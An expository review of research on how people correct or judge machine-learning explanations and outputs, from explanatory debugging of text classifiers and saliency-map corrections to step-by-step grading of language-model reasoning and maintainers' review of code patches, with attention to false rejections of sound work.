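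Suppose "Stanley" has occurred five times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, and the sum in the formula is 100 for both. The word's probabilities are then 6% and 1%, so a single "Stanley" multiplies the odds of hockey by six. EluciDebug shows the two probabilities as bars, and the user can drag either one. Dragging the baseball bar up until p is 6 makes the probabilities nearly equal, so "Stanley" then has little effect on the odds. Users can also add words to the classifier's list, remove words from it, or file a message in the right folder.

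Kulesza and colleagues designed the prototype on the principle that explanations should be truthful about how the classifier works and leave out nothing important, without overwhelming the user. To keep explanations manageable, EluciDebug starts with only ten words, since the classifier did no better with up to fifty. They also held that users should be able to correct the explanation itself, see what each small change does, and undo it. The system should always act on users' feedback, because earlier research on learning thermostats found that people stop giving feedback to a device that appears to disregard it.

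In an ordinary naive Bayes classifier, the imaginary occurrences matter less as real messages accumulate, so the data would gradually outweigh a user's mistaken edit. Kulesza and colleagues deliberately prevented this. Whenever the user files more messages, EluciDebug recalculates p so that the edit keeps its strength relative to the real counts. Because the system honours feedback this way, a false correction doesn't fade as evidence against it builds up.

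Kulesza and colleagues gave EluciDebug an undo button as a safeguard because users may make its predictions worse. But the button helps only if the user notices the harm. EluciDebug marks every prediction that has just flipped and every change in the classifier's confidence, but a user with a mistaken idea about a word may take these changes for progress.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full system, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only file messages.

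People with the full system ended with better classifiers than people who only filed messages, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. (F1 combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.) They also filed far fewer messages, 47 against 182, and each of their actions improved the score about twice as much. This is the basis for the claim that explanatory debugging is up to twice as efficient. But this comparison limited the classifiers to a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues recomputed the results using every word in the filed messages, the people who had only filed messages scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87.

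The full system also improved understanding. Participants had to explain why a similar classifier would put each of 12 short messages in one folder or the other. Those who had used the full system scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the other group's 10.4. About three quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. But only the full-system group had a chart of the important words during the test, so the chart accounts for part of the difference. Even with the chart, they scored only 1.8 out of 8 on how folder sizes affect a prediction.

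On average, users of the full system removed 7.4 of the classifier's ten initial words. The classifier had selected these words from only ten messages, so some were probably coincidental and worth removing. Others may have been good clues that looked irrelevant. The results are averages, and Kulesza and colleagues do not report how many participants removed good clues or finished with a worse classifier than they could have had.

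### Edits that lowered accuracy

The group's earlier work shows more clearly that users' corrections can do harm. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) built a program that assigned categories such as "seeking information" to segments of transcripts from research studies. It listed its reasons for each assignment, and users could delete reasons or add their own. The researchers gave 74 people different versions of the program, then trained the classifier twice on each person's input, once using only the categories they had assigned and once using their reasons as well.

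In the best of four versions, people's reasons improved the classifier's score by 18% on average, but the results ranged from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. In the other three versions, the reasons made no significant difference overall, and Kulesza and colleagues report that many of the changes "did more harm than good". The classifiers with and without the reasons learned from the same category assignments, so the harm must have come from the reasons or from how the program used them. Some users may have deleted sound logic, and others may have added reasonable but rare phrases that the program weighted heavily.

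Some remarks from the study suggest why people reject sound logic. One participant said that a bar comparing how often the program used each category made them want to even out the categories, which probably affected their answers. Reasons based on the absence of a word also confused many participants, such as when a missing question mark counted as evidence that a speaker was not asking for information. Such a reason can be valid, but it looks strange in a list, and the program let users delete anything that seemed wrong.

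A more general problem is that people read statistical clues as rules. In a preliminary study with nine students, Kulesza and colleagues found that participants understood that the program used probabilities but still expected it to follow fixed rules. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011), one pair of students considered which words should send an email to a particular folder. They rejected "working" because it could be used for anything, "scheduling" because it could be news, and "scientist" because it could be personal. These would be good objections to a rule, but a statistical clue only has to occur more often in one folder than in another, and such words often occur in both.

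The 22 students in that study worked in pairs and got stuck an average of 29 times per 40-minute session. Choosing which word or message to change accounted for 40% of these difficulties, more than any other kind, which is unsurprising given that the emails contained about 6,000 different words. Kulesza and colleagues also mention that some users' corrections had made the predictions worse in the group's previous experiments, but they do not say how many users did this.

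### Correcting an explanation that was already right

To measure false corrections directly, researchers need to know that an explanation was right before the user changed it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, did this in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were exactly around the face.

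Pesenti and colleagues measured how much of the original box the participant's final box overlapped. A participant who confirmed a box scored 1, and one who moved it completely away scored 0. The averages were as follows, with the second experiment's figures coming from its final session:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct box, easy image | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correct box, difficult image | 0.67 | 0.74 |
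| Wrong box, all images | 0.18 | 0.31 |

These numbers measure how much the boxes overlap, not what share of them people moved. An average of 0.67 could mean that everyone shifted the box by a third of its width, or that a third of people moved it completely off the face and the rest confirmed it. Participants were instructed to move the box if it could be even slightly better, which probably encouraged small adjustments. So the results do not give a false rejection rate.

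The low figures for wrong boxes do show that participants noticed most of the errors. In the first experiment, half of the wrong boxes missed the face entirely and the other half covered a quarter of it, so a participant who corrected them all perfectly would have scored 0.125, which is close to the actual figure of 0.18. In the second experiment, more of the wrong boxes covered part of the face, so perfect correction would have scored about 0.19. This explains some of the rise to 0.31.

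People moved correct boxes much further on difficult images than on easy ones, and any move made a correct box less accurate. The difference partly reflects how Pesenti and colleagues chose the difficult images, which were those on which people in a pilot study had placed boxes least accurately. But one would also expect it from reviewers who cannot see the answer clearly and have to decide whether to defer to the model.

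Whether the review helped overall depends on how often the model was right. In the first experiment, people's final boxes covered 80% of the face when the original box was correct and 69% when it was wrong. With 60% of the boxes correct, the average coverage was 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 65% before review and about 76% afterwards. If the same people reviewed a better model in the same way, the benefit would shrink and then disappear once about 74% of the boxes were correct. Above that threshold, the corrections would make the explanations worse on average. In the second experiment, the threshold is about 76%.

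The base-rate problem that affects verdicts also affects corrections. The calculation assumes that people would not confirm boxes more readily as the model improved. It also assumes that a small shift matters in proportion to its size, though a model trained on the corrected boxes might tolerate small, scattered shifts quite well.

### Does correcting a model make people distrust it?

A reviewer's willingness to object may also depend on what they have just seen or done. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system's weaknesses early relied more on themselves and made fewer errors in their task, but underestimated what the system could do. People who saw its strengths first relied on it too much.

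Pesenti and colleagues looked for a similar effect by changing when the wrong boxes appeared. In the first experiment, the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for some participants, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed at 60% for the rest. The only clear effect was on difficult images with wrong boxes, where participants who had seen most of the errors early kept an average overlap of 0.19 with the wrong boxes, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups. In the second experiment, participants believed that the developers had updated the model between two sessions, and the model's earlier accuracy had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it afterwards.

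The two findings may be compatible. Nourani and colleagues let people choose which items to inspect but did not let them make corrections. Pesenti and colleagues asked for a correction to every image, and people can usually find a face without help. First impressions may matter more when the reviewer depends on the system for the answer. The face experiments suggest that first impressions are a minor problem in this kind of debugging, and randomizing the order of items would reduce it further.

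Correcting a model may also lower people's opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, used a simulated program that finds objects in images. People who gave it feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not its accuracy improved in response. Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, reports three experiments with the same result for tasks that have an objectively correct answer. Ragan worked on both papers, so confirmation from another group would be valuable.

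Pesenti and colleagues do not contradict the finding by Honeycutt and colleagues, because everyone in their experiments gave feedback and they could not compare correctors with people who only watched. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, each round of corrections could leave the user more suspicious of a model that has improved. Lower trust might then make the user more willing to object, and false corrections would become more common. That last step is a guess, because people who report less trust do not always act differently.

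The explanations themselves can have a larger effect on trust. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of a program's training session. The program made the same predictions in each, wrong at first and then right. 65% of the students believed it had learned to classify correctly when they saw no explanations, 77% when the explanations settled on the right rule, and 29% when the explanations never did. The students had reason to be suspicious in the last version, but the same reaction to an unfaithful explanation would make them distrust a program that had learned the right rule.

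### How a correction enters training

Changing one word's weight in EluciDebug is simple because each weight belongs to one word. A neural network has no single number for "the corner of the image", so the correction has to enter through training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

L = L_pred + λ Σ_n Σ_d [ M_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk ]²

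L_pred is the usual measure of how wrong the predictions are. The value x_nd is feature d of example n, such as one pixel in one image, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k. M_nd is the user's correction, which is 1 if the user marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the kind of sensitivity that a gradient saliency map shows. Training pushes this sensitivity towards zero wherever M is 1, and λ sets how strongly it does so compared with getting the labels right.

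Teso and Kersting's method changes the training data instead. For every feature the user marks as irrelevant, the program makes several copies of the example, called counterexamples. It gives the marked feature a random or different value in each copy and keeps the label the same. The feature no longer predicts the label in these copies, so using it helps the network less. The method works with any kind of classifier.

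Both methods work well when the corrections are right. Teso and Kersting used small pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. One counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and the gradient penalty raised it to about 85%. A computer program supplied all the corrections, which Teso and Kersting assumed were correct and complete.

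### Forbidding a valid feature

Now suppose that the user is wrong. In an invented collection with equal numbers of hockey and baseball messages, "Stanley" appears in 90% of the hockey messages and 10% of the baseball ones, because hockey fans keep writing about the Stanley Cup. "Goal" appears in 70% and 30%. Within each topic the two words occur independently. Let x be 1 if a word is present and −1 if it is absent. The best classifier that uses both words computes

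log-odds of hockey = 2.20 x_Stanley + 0.85 x_goal

where 2.20 is the logarithm of 90/10 and 0.85 that of 70/30. When the words point to different topics, the classifier follows "Stanley", which has the larger weight, and it gets 90% of the messages right.

A user who knows nothing about hockey takes "Stanley" for a surname and marks it as irrelevant in every message. For a message that contains both words, the classifier gives hockey a probability p of about 95%, so its prediction error, −log p, is only about 0.05. With two classes, the derivative in the gradient penalty is w(1 − 2p), where w is the weight of "Stanley". Here that is about −2.0, and its square is 4.0. Even with λ at 1, the penalty for this message is more than 80 times the prediction error, and the way to reduce it is to shrink the weights.

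At λ = 1, "Stanley" still has a larger weight than "goal" after training, so the mistake does not change the classifier's decisions. At λ = 100, the weight of "Stanley" falls well below that of "goal", so the classifier follows "goal" when the two disagree, and its accuracy drops from 90% to 70%.

Adding counterexamples has the same effect. Suppose the program adds three copies of each message, with "Stanley" randomly present or absent in each copy. The word then appears in (90% + 3 × 50%) / 4 = 60% of the hockey messages in the training data, while "goal" stays at 70%. The classifier again relies on "goal" and gets 70% of real messages right.

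A developer can't identify the mistake from the fall in accuracy alone, because a genuine repair can cause the same fall. Suppose "Stanley" really was the surname of a man who posted constantly to the hockey group that year. Forbidding the word would still lower accuracy on that year's messages from 90% to 70%, but it would be right, because the clue will fail once he stops posting. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs messages from another year or a reviewer who knows that the Stanley Cup is a hockey trophy.

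### Testing the methods with bad feedback

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when feedback is imperfect. They compared six ways of training on corrections, using handwritten digits with the same kind of grey corner square. An uncorrected network got 78.9% of the test digits right, compared with 98.8% for a network trained on digits without squares.

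Correct feedback marked the whole square, or, for the one method that rewards a network for looking in the right place, the digit. Incomplete feedback marked half of the relevant region. Arbitrary feedback marked a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge. The table gives the average change in test accuracy over five runs, in percentage points:

| Method | Arbitrary | Incomplete | Correct |
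|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 |
| Penalty on a coarser saliency map (Grad-CAM) | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 |
| Penalty using influence functions | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 |
| Penalty using contextual decomposition | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 |
| Reward for using the digit | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 |

Incomplete feedback helped in every case, and with four of the methods it worked nearly as well as correct feedback. This is encouraging, because a user who marks only part of a decoy has still understood the problem. Counterexamples did worst, since half of the square remained in the added images and the network could still use it.

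The results for arbitrary feedback are harder to interpret. The fall of 22.1 points has a standard deviation of 39.6, so the runs must have varied widely. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training sometimes collapsed and left the network guessing. The same method lost 37.3 points on similar pictures of clothing. The gain of 17.8 points came from a method that helped about as much when the feedback was arbitrary as when it was correct, so most of the improvement cannot have come from what the user said. With the other four methods, arbitrary feedback changed accuracy on the digits by less than five points.

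Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust to feedback of varying quality. That seems fair for incomplete feedback, but the arbitrary rectangles are a weak test of false corrections. They were placed away from both the digit and the square, so the network never had to ignore anything useful. A network loses little by ignoring a blank patch at the edge of an image, whereas the user who forbids "Stanley" takes away the classifier's best clue.

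A random mask that sometimes covered useful features would do less damage than a consistent mistake. In the hockey example, suppose that each message has ten possible clues, the user forbids one at random, and the program then adds three counterexamples. "Stanley" would still appear in 87% of the hockey messages in the training data and "goal" in about 69%, so the classifier would keep relying on "Stanley" and stay at 90%. Random mistakes are spread across different features and mostly leave the strongest clue in place. A person with a wrong belief about "Stanley" forbids the same word every time, and colleagues who share the belief will forbid it too.

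Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty needed correct masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the grey square. They present this as a strength, which it is when the feedback is correct. But the penalty applies wrong masks in the same way as correct ones, so a few dozen confident mistakes might be enough to suppress a valid feature.

The same experiments show how a reviewer could also make a false correction after a successful repair. The gradient penalty brought accuracy on the digits back to 98.8%, the same as for a network that had never seen the squares. Gradient maps of the repaired network no longer marked the square at all, but LIME maps still marked about 32% of its area as more important than average, down from 60%. The network evidently no longer relied on the square to any important extent, but a reviewer who checked it with LIME might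 conclude that the repair had failed and correct the network again.

It is harder to know when to stop correcting a model that works with real images. Friedrich and colleagues also used photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches beside some of the lesions give away the diagnosis. None of the six methods improved accuracy on test images without patches, although most of the maps marked the patches less. The gradient penalty discourages a network from using the patches but does not specify what it should use instead. After this penalty was applied, one map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, a possible shortcut the researchers had not known about.

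These tests used computer-generated masks, and the face experiments collected corrections from people but did not train a model. Teso and Kersting's experiment with small coloured grids comes closest to showing what a consistent human mistake could do. A grid was positive if its four corners had the same colour or if the three middle squares in the top row all had different colours. Every grid satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels fitted both rules equally well. Teso and Kersting then gave the classifier corrections based on one rule, and repeated the experiment with the other.

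One type of classifier hardly responded to the corrections. Another, which concentrates its weight on a few features, moved towards whichever rule the corrections favoured. Without corrections, it tended towards the top-row rule, but corrections were enough to turn it towards the corner rule. If only the top-row rule held outside the available grids, a user who firmly believed in the corner rule would have taught the classifier the wrong rule, and its accuracy on those grids would not have revealed the mistake.

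## Reading a language model's written reasoning

A reasoning trace looks easier to check than a saliency map because it consists of ordinary sentences. It is also closer to the language model's calculation, since the model writes the trace piece by piece and uses everything written so far as input for the next piece. But much of the calculation still happens inside the network, and developers train reasoning models mainly to reach right answers, not to write for reviewers.

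### What makes a trace hard to judge

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's written reasoning on a geometry problem. A chord AB cuts off a 120-degree arc of a circle, C is a point on that arc, and D is a point on the chord with AD = 2, DB = 1 and DC = √2. The task is to find the area of triangle ABC. The model writes that the angle at C is 60 degrees, then writes "Wait, no" and that the angle is not necessarily 60 degrees, but finally settles on 60 degrees.

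A reader has to work out which of these statements to believe. The doubts about the 60-degree angle were justified, because C lies on the 120-degree arc, which makes the angle 120 degrees. The answer can still be correct, though. Exactly two points on the circle are at the right distance from D, one on each side of the chord and equally far from it. The 60-degree angle belongs to the wrong point, but the triangle's area is 3√2/4 for both. A reviewer would be right to mark the angle as wrong, but rejecting a correct area because of it would be a false rejection.

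Traces contain more reconsideration on harder problems. Yang and colleagues counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" in one model's traces. The traces averaged about 7 steps and 2.5 such words on grade-school math problems, compared with about 26 steps and 12 such words on problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. So traces are messiest on the problems that reviewers are least able to solve themselves.

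A trace can also leave out how the model reached its answer. A model might recall a result from its training data and then write out a derivation it did not need, and a reader could not tell this from the text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, cite several studies that found mismatches between models' answers and their reasoning texts. Omissions can hide bugs, but they can also hide good reasons, so a sound conclusion may look like a guess if the model does not write out a routine step.

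Finally, a step that reads badly may not matter to the result. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) distinguishes correct steps from steps the solution needs, and points out that necessity can be harder to define consistently than correctness. In *PRO-Step* (2026), two language models followed the same instructions to grade the same steps in traces from a system that searches for documents and then answers questions. They agreed closely on answers, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On reasoning steps, where they judged whether a step added anything new and useful, kappa was only 0.12. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of this comparison, and kappa can be low even when graders usually agree, if nearly all steps deserve the same label. Still, a reviewer who objects that a step is pointless has a much weaker case than one who has found a wrong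 sum.

### Which sentences influence the next ones?

Levy and colleagues tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They gave 15 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school math problems, to two openly available reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Both models solved every problem.

To establish what influenced a given sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. They ran the models in a mode where the same input always produces the same output, so any change had to come from the deletion. In symbols, sentence s_c influences a later sentence s_t if

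M(q, s_1, …, s_t−1) ≉ M(q, s_1, …, s_t−1 without s_c)

where q is the problem, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The test never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written that sentence again. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes.

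Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a problem and the trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked as options. Participants had to pick the one that influenced the target. As a hint, they saw how the target sentence began when the influential sentence was missing. The best scorers earned a bonus.

On average, participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Pooling the answers helped only a little. The most popular option was right on about 40% of the questions, and it was no more accurate on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose it.

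The model was the only factor that made a clear difference. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The second figure is lower than guessing would produce, which suggests that plausible wrong options attracted people. With only about 25 questions per model, the gap may partly reflect which questions the researchers selected. But since both models had solved all the problems, how well people followed a trace was unrelated here to how well the model performed.

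In one question, a shopper bought 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 correctly worked out a total of $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" At least half of the participants thought this remark depended on the sentence that calculated the reduced price. Deleting that sentence made no difference, but deleting the trace's opening, "Okay, let's see," made the model skip the remark and go straight to the total. Although the calculation was correct, a reviewer might easily take the remark as a sign that the model had noticed a fault.

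Levy and colleagues conclude that people's interpretation of a trace differs from the process that produced it. Their result supports this for the influence of one sentence on the next, but it is weaker evidence about whether people followed the argument. In another of their examples, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence had quoted the 60 metres from the problem, yet the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the quotation probably changed nothing because the model could still read the number in the problem. A participant who chose the quotation would have understood where the information came from and still been marked wrong. Some of the measured influences may also be slight. If a model is almost equally likely to write either of two sentences, a trivial deletion can change which one it writes.

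The study's result is more worrying for correcting a model's reasoning than for checking its answers. A reviewer who wants to change how a model reached a conclusion will often edit a sentence that seems responsible but had no influence. The study does not show that people reject correct answers, because although every answer in it was correct, participants didn't have to judge any answers or steps. Someone could fail this test and still check every sum accurately.

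### Grading mathematics step by step

A reviewer can check whether each step is correct without knowing what the model used it for. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) organized this kind of checking for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for competition problems. They used it to train a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is right.

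The labellers saw the problem and its correct final answer, but not a worked solution, since that might have biased them towards one approach. They labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and appropriate, and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step met the same conditions and also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, and the labellers normally stopped at the first negative step.

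Under these instructions, labelers should mark a correct step negative if it is not easy to verify, such as one that compresses a page of algebra into a single line. This is a reasonable way to encourage reasoning that people can check, but anyone who later reads the label as a judgment of correctness will count a sound step as faulty.

The choice of solutions may also have led labelers to reject sound steps. For most of the project, Lightman and colleagues selected solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their reward model at the time rated highly. Only about 13% of the solutions in this phase ended in the right answer. A labeler who sees a wrong answer knows there is a mistake somewhere, and may blame a sound step that looks odder than the real mistake. The labeler would be right that the solution is wrong but would have rejected the wrong step, and because labelling stops there,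 the real mistake further down would go unmarked.

Lightman and colleagues screened their labelers before the main phase. Each labeler graded 30 solutions for which the researchers had marked the acceptable places to find an error, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers also gave labelers further test questions throughout the project. In a talk on the work, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that the team had recruited mathematics and physics PhD students, and that harder problems would require people with even more expertise.

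The labels were good enough to train a useful reward model, which picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. A reward model trained only on final answers managed 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two reward models had different training data, but the one trained on step-by-step labels also did better in a smaller, controlled comparison. Reasoning that people approve step by step is therefore more likely to end in the right answer, at least for this kind of mathematics. The labelers were looking for mistakes, not grading style, so these results don't show that readability itself is a sign of correctness.

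### How often do graders reject sound steps?

Lightman and colleagues' account of how they collected PRM800K gives no error rate for its labels, so it does not support the claim, sometimes made, that about 20% of them are wrong. The 75% threshold was the minimum for admission, not an error rate. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an earlier project, removed about 20% of its data, but from a different dataset. It dropped labels from annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists two discussions whose titles question PRM800K's labels, but these are no basis for estimating an error rate. Even a reliable overall rate would not show how many of the errors were sound steps marked negative.

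The proportion of wrong labels matters for training as well as for judging the labelers. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that randomly flipping PRM800K labels did much more damage to reward models that score steps directly than to those that first write out a check.

Better evidence on false rejections comes from *ProcessBench*, for which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. The experts had to find the first mistake in a model's solution or declare that there was none. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts graded each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total.

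Zheng and colleagues report how many experts it took to reach agreement, and this makes it possible to work out how often individual experts objected to solutions that three of their colleagues judged sound:

| Problem collection | Sound solutions to which at least one expert objected | Share of all verdicts on sound solutions that were objections |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 4% | 1.5% |
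| MATH (high-school competitions) | 8% | 3.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 15% | 6.5% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 20% | 8.0% |

All these solutions also had the right final answer, so most of the objections were probably false rejections. The rate increases with difficulty, and the true rate is probably higher because the calculation leaves out solutions the experts could not agree on. But a lone objector has sometimes noticed a real gap that the others missed.

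The same data show why checking only the final answer isn't enough. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH problems. Some of these verdicts may be too harsh, since a missing justification counted as an error. Zheng and colleagues also discarded the few solutions that the experts had approved despite a wrong final answer. If three experts rejected a sound solution, no similar check would have caught the mistake, and the solution would have stayed in the dataset as faulty.

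### When a trace recovers from a mistake

In one PRM800K solution, a model tried to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps describe a plan, and the labeler marked them neutral. The third step factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ × 5⁵, so the labeler marked it negative and stopped. The model then correctly counted 18 factors of 2 in 20!, but that step has no label in PRM800K.

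Other projects label such steps as incorrect. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, annotators identified the first major mistake, and the researchers labelled that step and all later ones "incorrect". The label was meant to show whether the solution so far was correct. In that sense it is accurate even on a correct step that follows a mistake, because the solution still contains the mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses the same rule but describes the labels as assessing each step. By that description, the label on the correct count of 18 would be wrong, even though the annotator correctly identified the first mistake.

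Many researchers avoid the problem by ignoring the steps after the first error. Annotators skipped them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes dropping them from training data on the grounds that their validity no longer matters. Zheng and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that graders can reasonably disagree about how to judge valid algebra that starts from a wrong value of x.

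This matters mainly because reasoning models often recover from their mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that a step following an error be judged incorrect if it builds on the error (error propagation) and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, sound approach (error cessation).

They also tested how three publicly available reward models handle recovery, using two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. Solutions in one set contained no mistakes, while those in the other contained mistakes that the model had corrected along the way. The shares of solutions that the reward models rejected were:

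| Reward model | No mistakes | Corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2% | 12% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 7% | 41% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 21% | 73% |

Yang and colleagues counted these as false rejections because they scored solutions by whether they end up right. If every step had to be right, graders would be correct to reject the solutions with corrected mistakes. The graders here were programs, and people may find it easier to recognize a correction when a model writes "Wait, no". But a person told to reject a solution at its first mistake would reject every solution in the second set, however well they understood it.

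The evidence is mixed on whether the high rejection rates come from training data that stop at the first mistake. Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model on PRM800K, which stops at the first mistake, and tested it on individual steps of long traces. The model rejected only about 4% of the correct steps. Its main weakness was approving faulty steps, which made up 36% of those it accepted.

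Math-Shepherd's labels came from an automatic method, which Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. In the version they tested, a program writes eight continuations from a given step and counts the step as correct if at least one reaches the right answer. The method therefore wrongly rejects a sound step if the program can't finish the problem, and wrongly approves a faulty step if the program later corrects it. Labels made this way matched human labels on PRM800K's test solutions only 61% to 67% of the time.

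Poor labels do not fully explain the rejections either. In Yang and colleagues' test, the public Math-Shepherd model rejected 62% of the correct steps, while a model they trained on the Math-Shepherd data rejected less than 1%. But nearly 39% of the steps their model approved were faulty. The two models may differ partly in their criterion for accepting a step.

Yang and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to label steps according to their new rules, and asked people with university degrees to check the labels. The checkers accepted 96.3% of them, but they saw o1's verdict and reasons before giving their own, so the figure may be higher than if they had graded the steps independently.

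## Experts who reject sound work or override sound advice

The experts who graded mathematics for *ProcessBench* had a fairly clear standard and seldom objected to sound solutions. Software developers review one another's code by looser standards and seem to disagree much more.

### Maintainers who turned down code their projects had accepted

In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of how experienced developers judge AI-written code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with automated tests that check whether a patch (a proposed code change) fixes the problem. Four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had originally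 accepted. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones.

They accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%). With so few patches, the rate could easily have been anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

Some of the other 15 verdicts may have been correct rejections, because the evidence that those patches were sound is weaker than it looks. All the human patches pass the tests, but developers often write such tests to go with a particular patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that these tests validate one specific change and do not set a general standard for solving the problem. A human patch would therefore pass its own tests almost automatically. The only other evidence is that someone originally accepted each patch, and that person may have made a mistake.

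The patches were old, and the projects' standards may also have changed since they were written. A maintainer who rejects a patch because it doesn't match how the project's developers write code today is right by current standards.

Other rejections probably came down to taste. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human patches got a rating of 80% or more. Since they accepted only 68%, at least 17% of the human patches were rejected despite being rated nearly ready, which is about half of all the rejections. In ordinary code review, the programmer would make the small changes these patches needed and the maintainer would then accept them.

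The maintainers also could not run the automated checks they normally rely on, because the researchers had restored each project to its state at the time of the patch. They knew that the patches had passed a set of tests, but a careful maintainer might still hesitate to accept code without running it.

METR does not report how many rejections had each cause, so the 32% is best read as a rough upper limit on how often these maintainers falsely rejected human patches. The true rate could be far lower. However, maintainers may have recognized some patches as ones the project had already accepted, which would make the 68% acceptance rate too high.

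People can also judge work by a standard that is not part of the task. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants images in which a simulated AI had marked the people near railway tracks. An instruction video explained that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Yet where the people in the images stood relative to the tracks affected participants' ratings more than any other factor. Maintainers could similarly apply an outside standard to a patch if they expect it to tidy up the surrounding code as well as fix the problem.

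### Why the human patches matter for judging the AI

If maintainers accept only 68% of human patches that were once good enough, an AI that wrote equally good patches would presumably also get about 68%. The human patches score 100% on the tests, so comparing the AI's acceptance rate directly with its test score would make it look worse than it is. METR therefore divides the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' test scores and their lower acceptance rates from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2.

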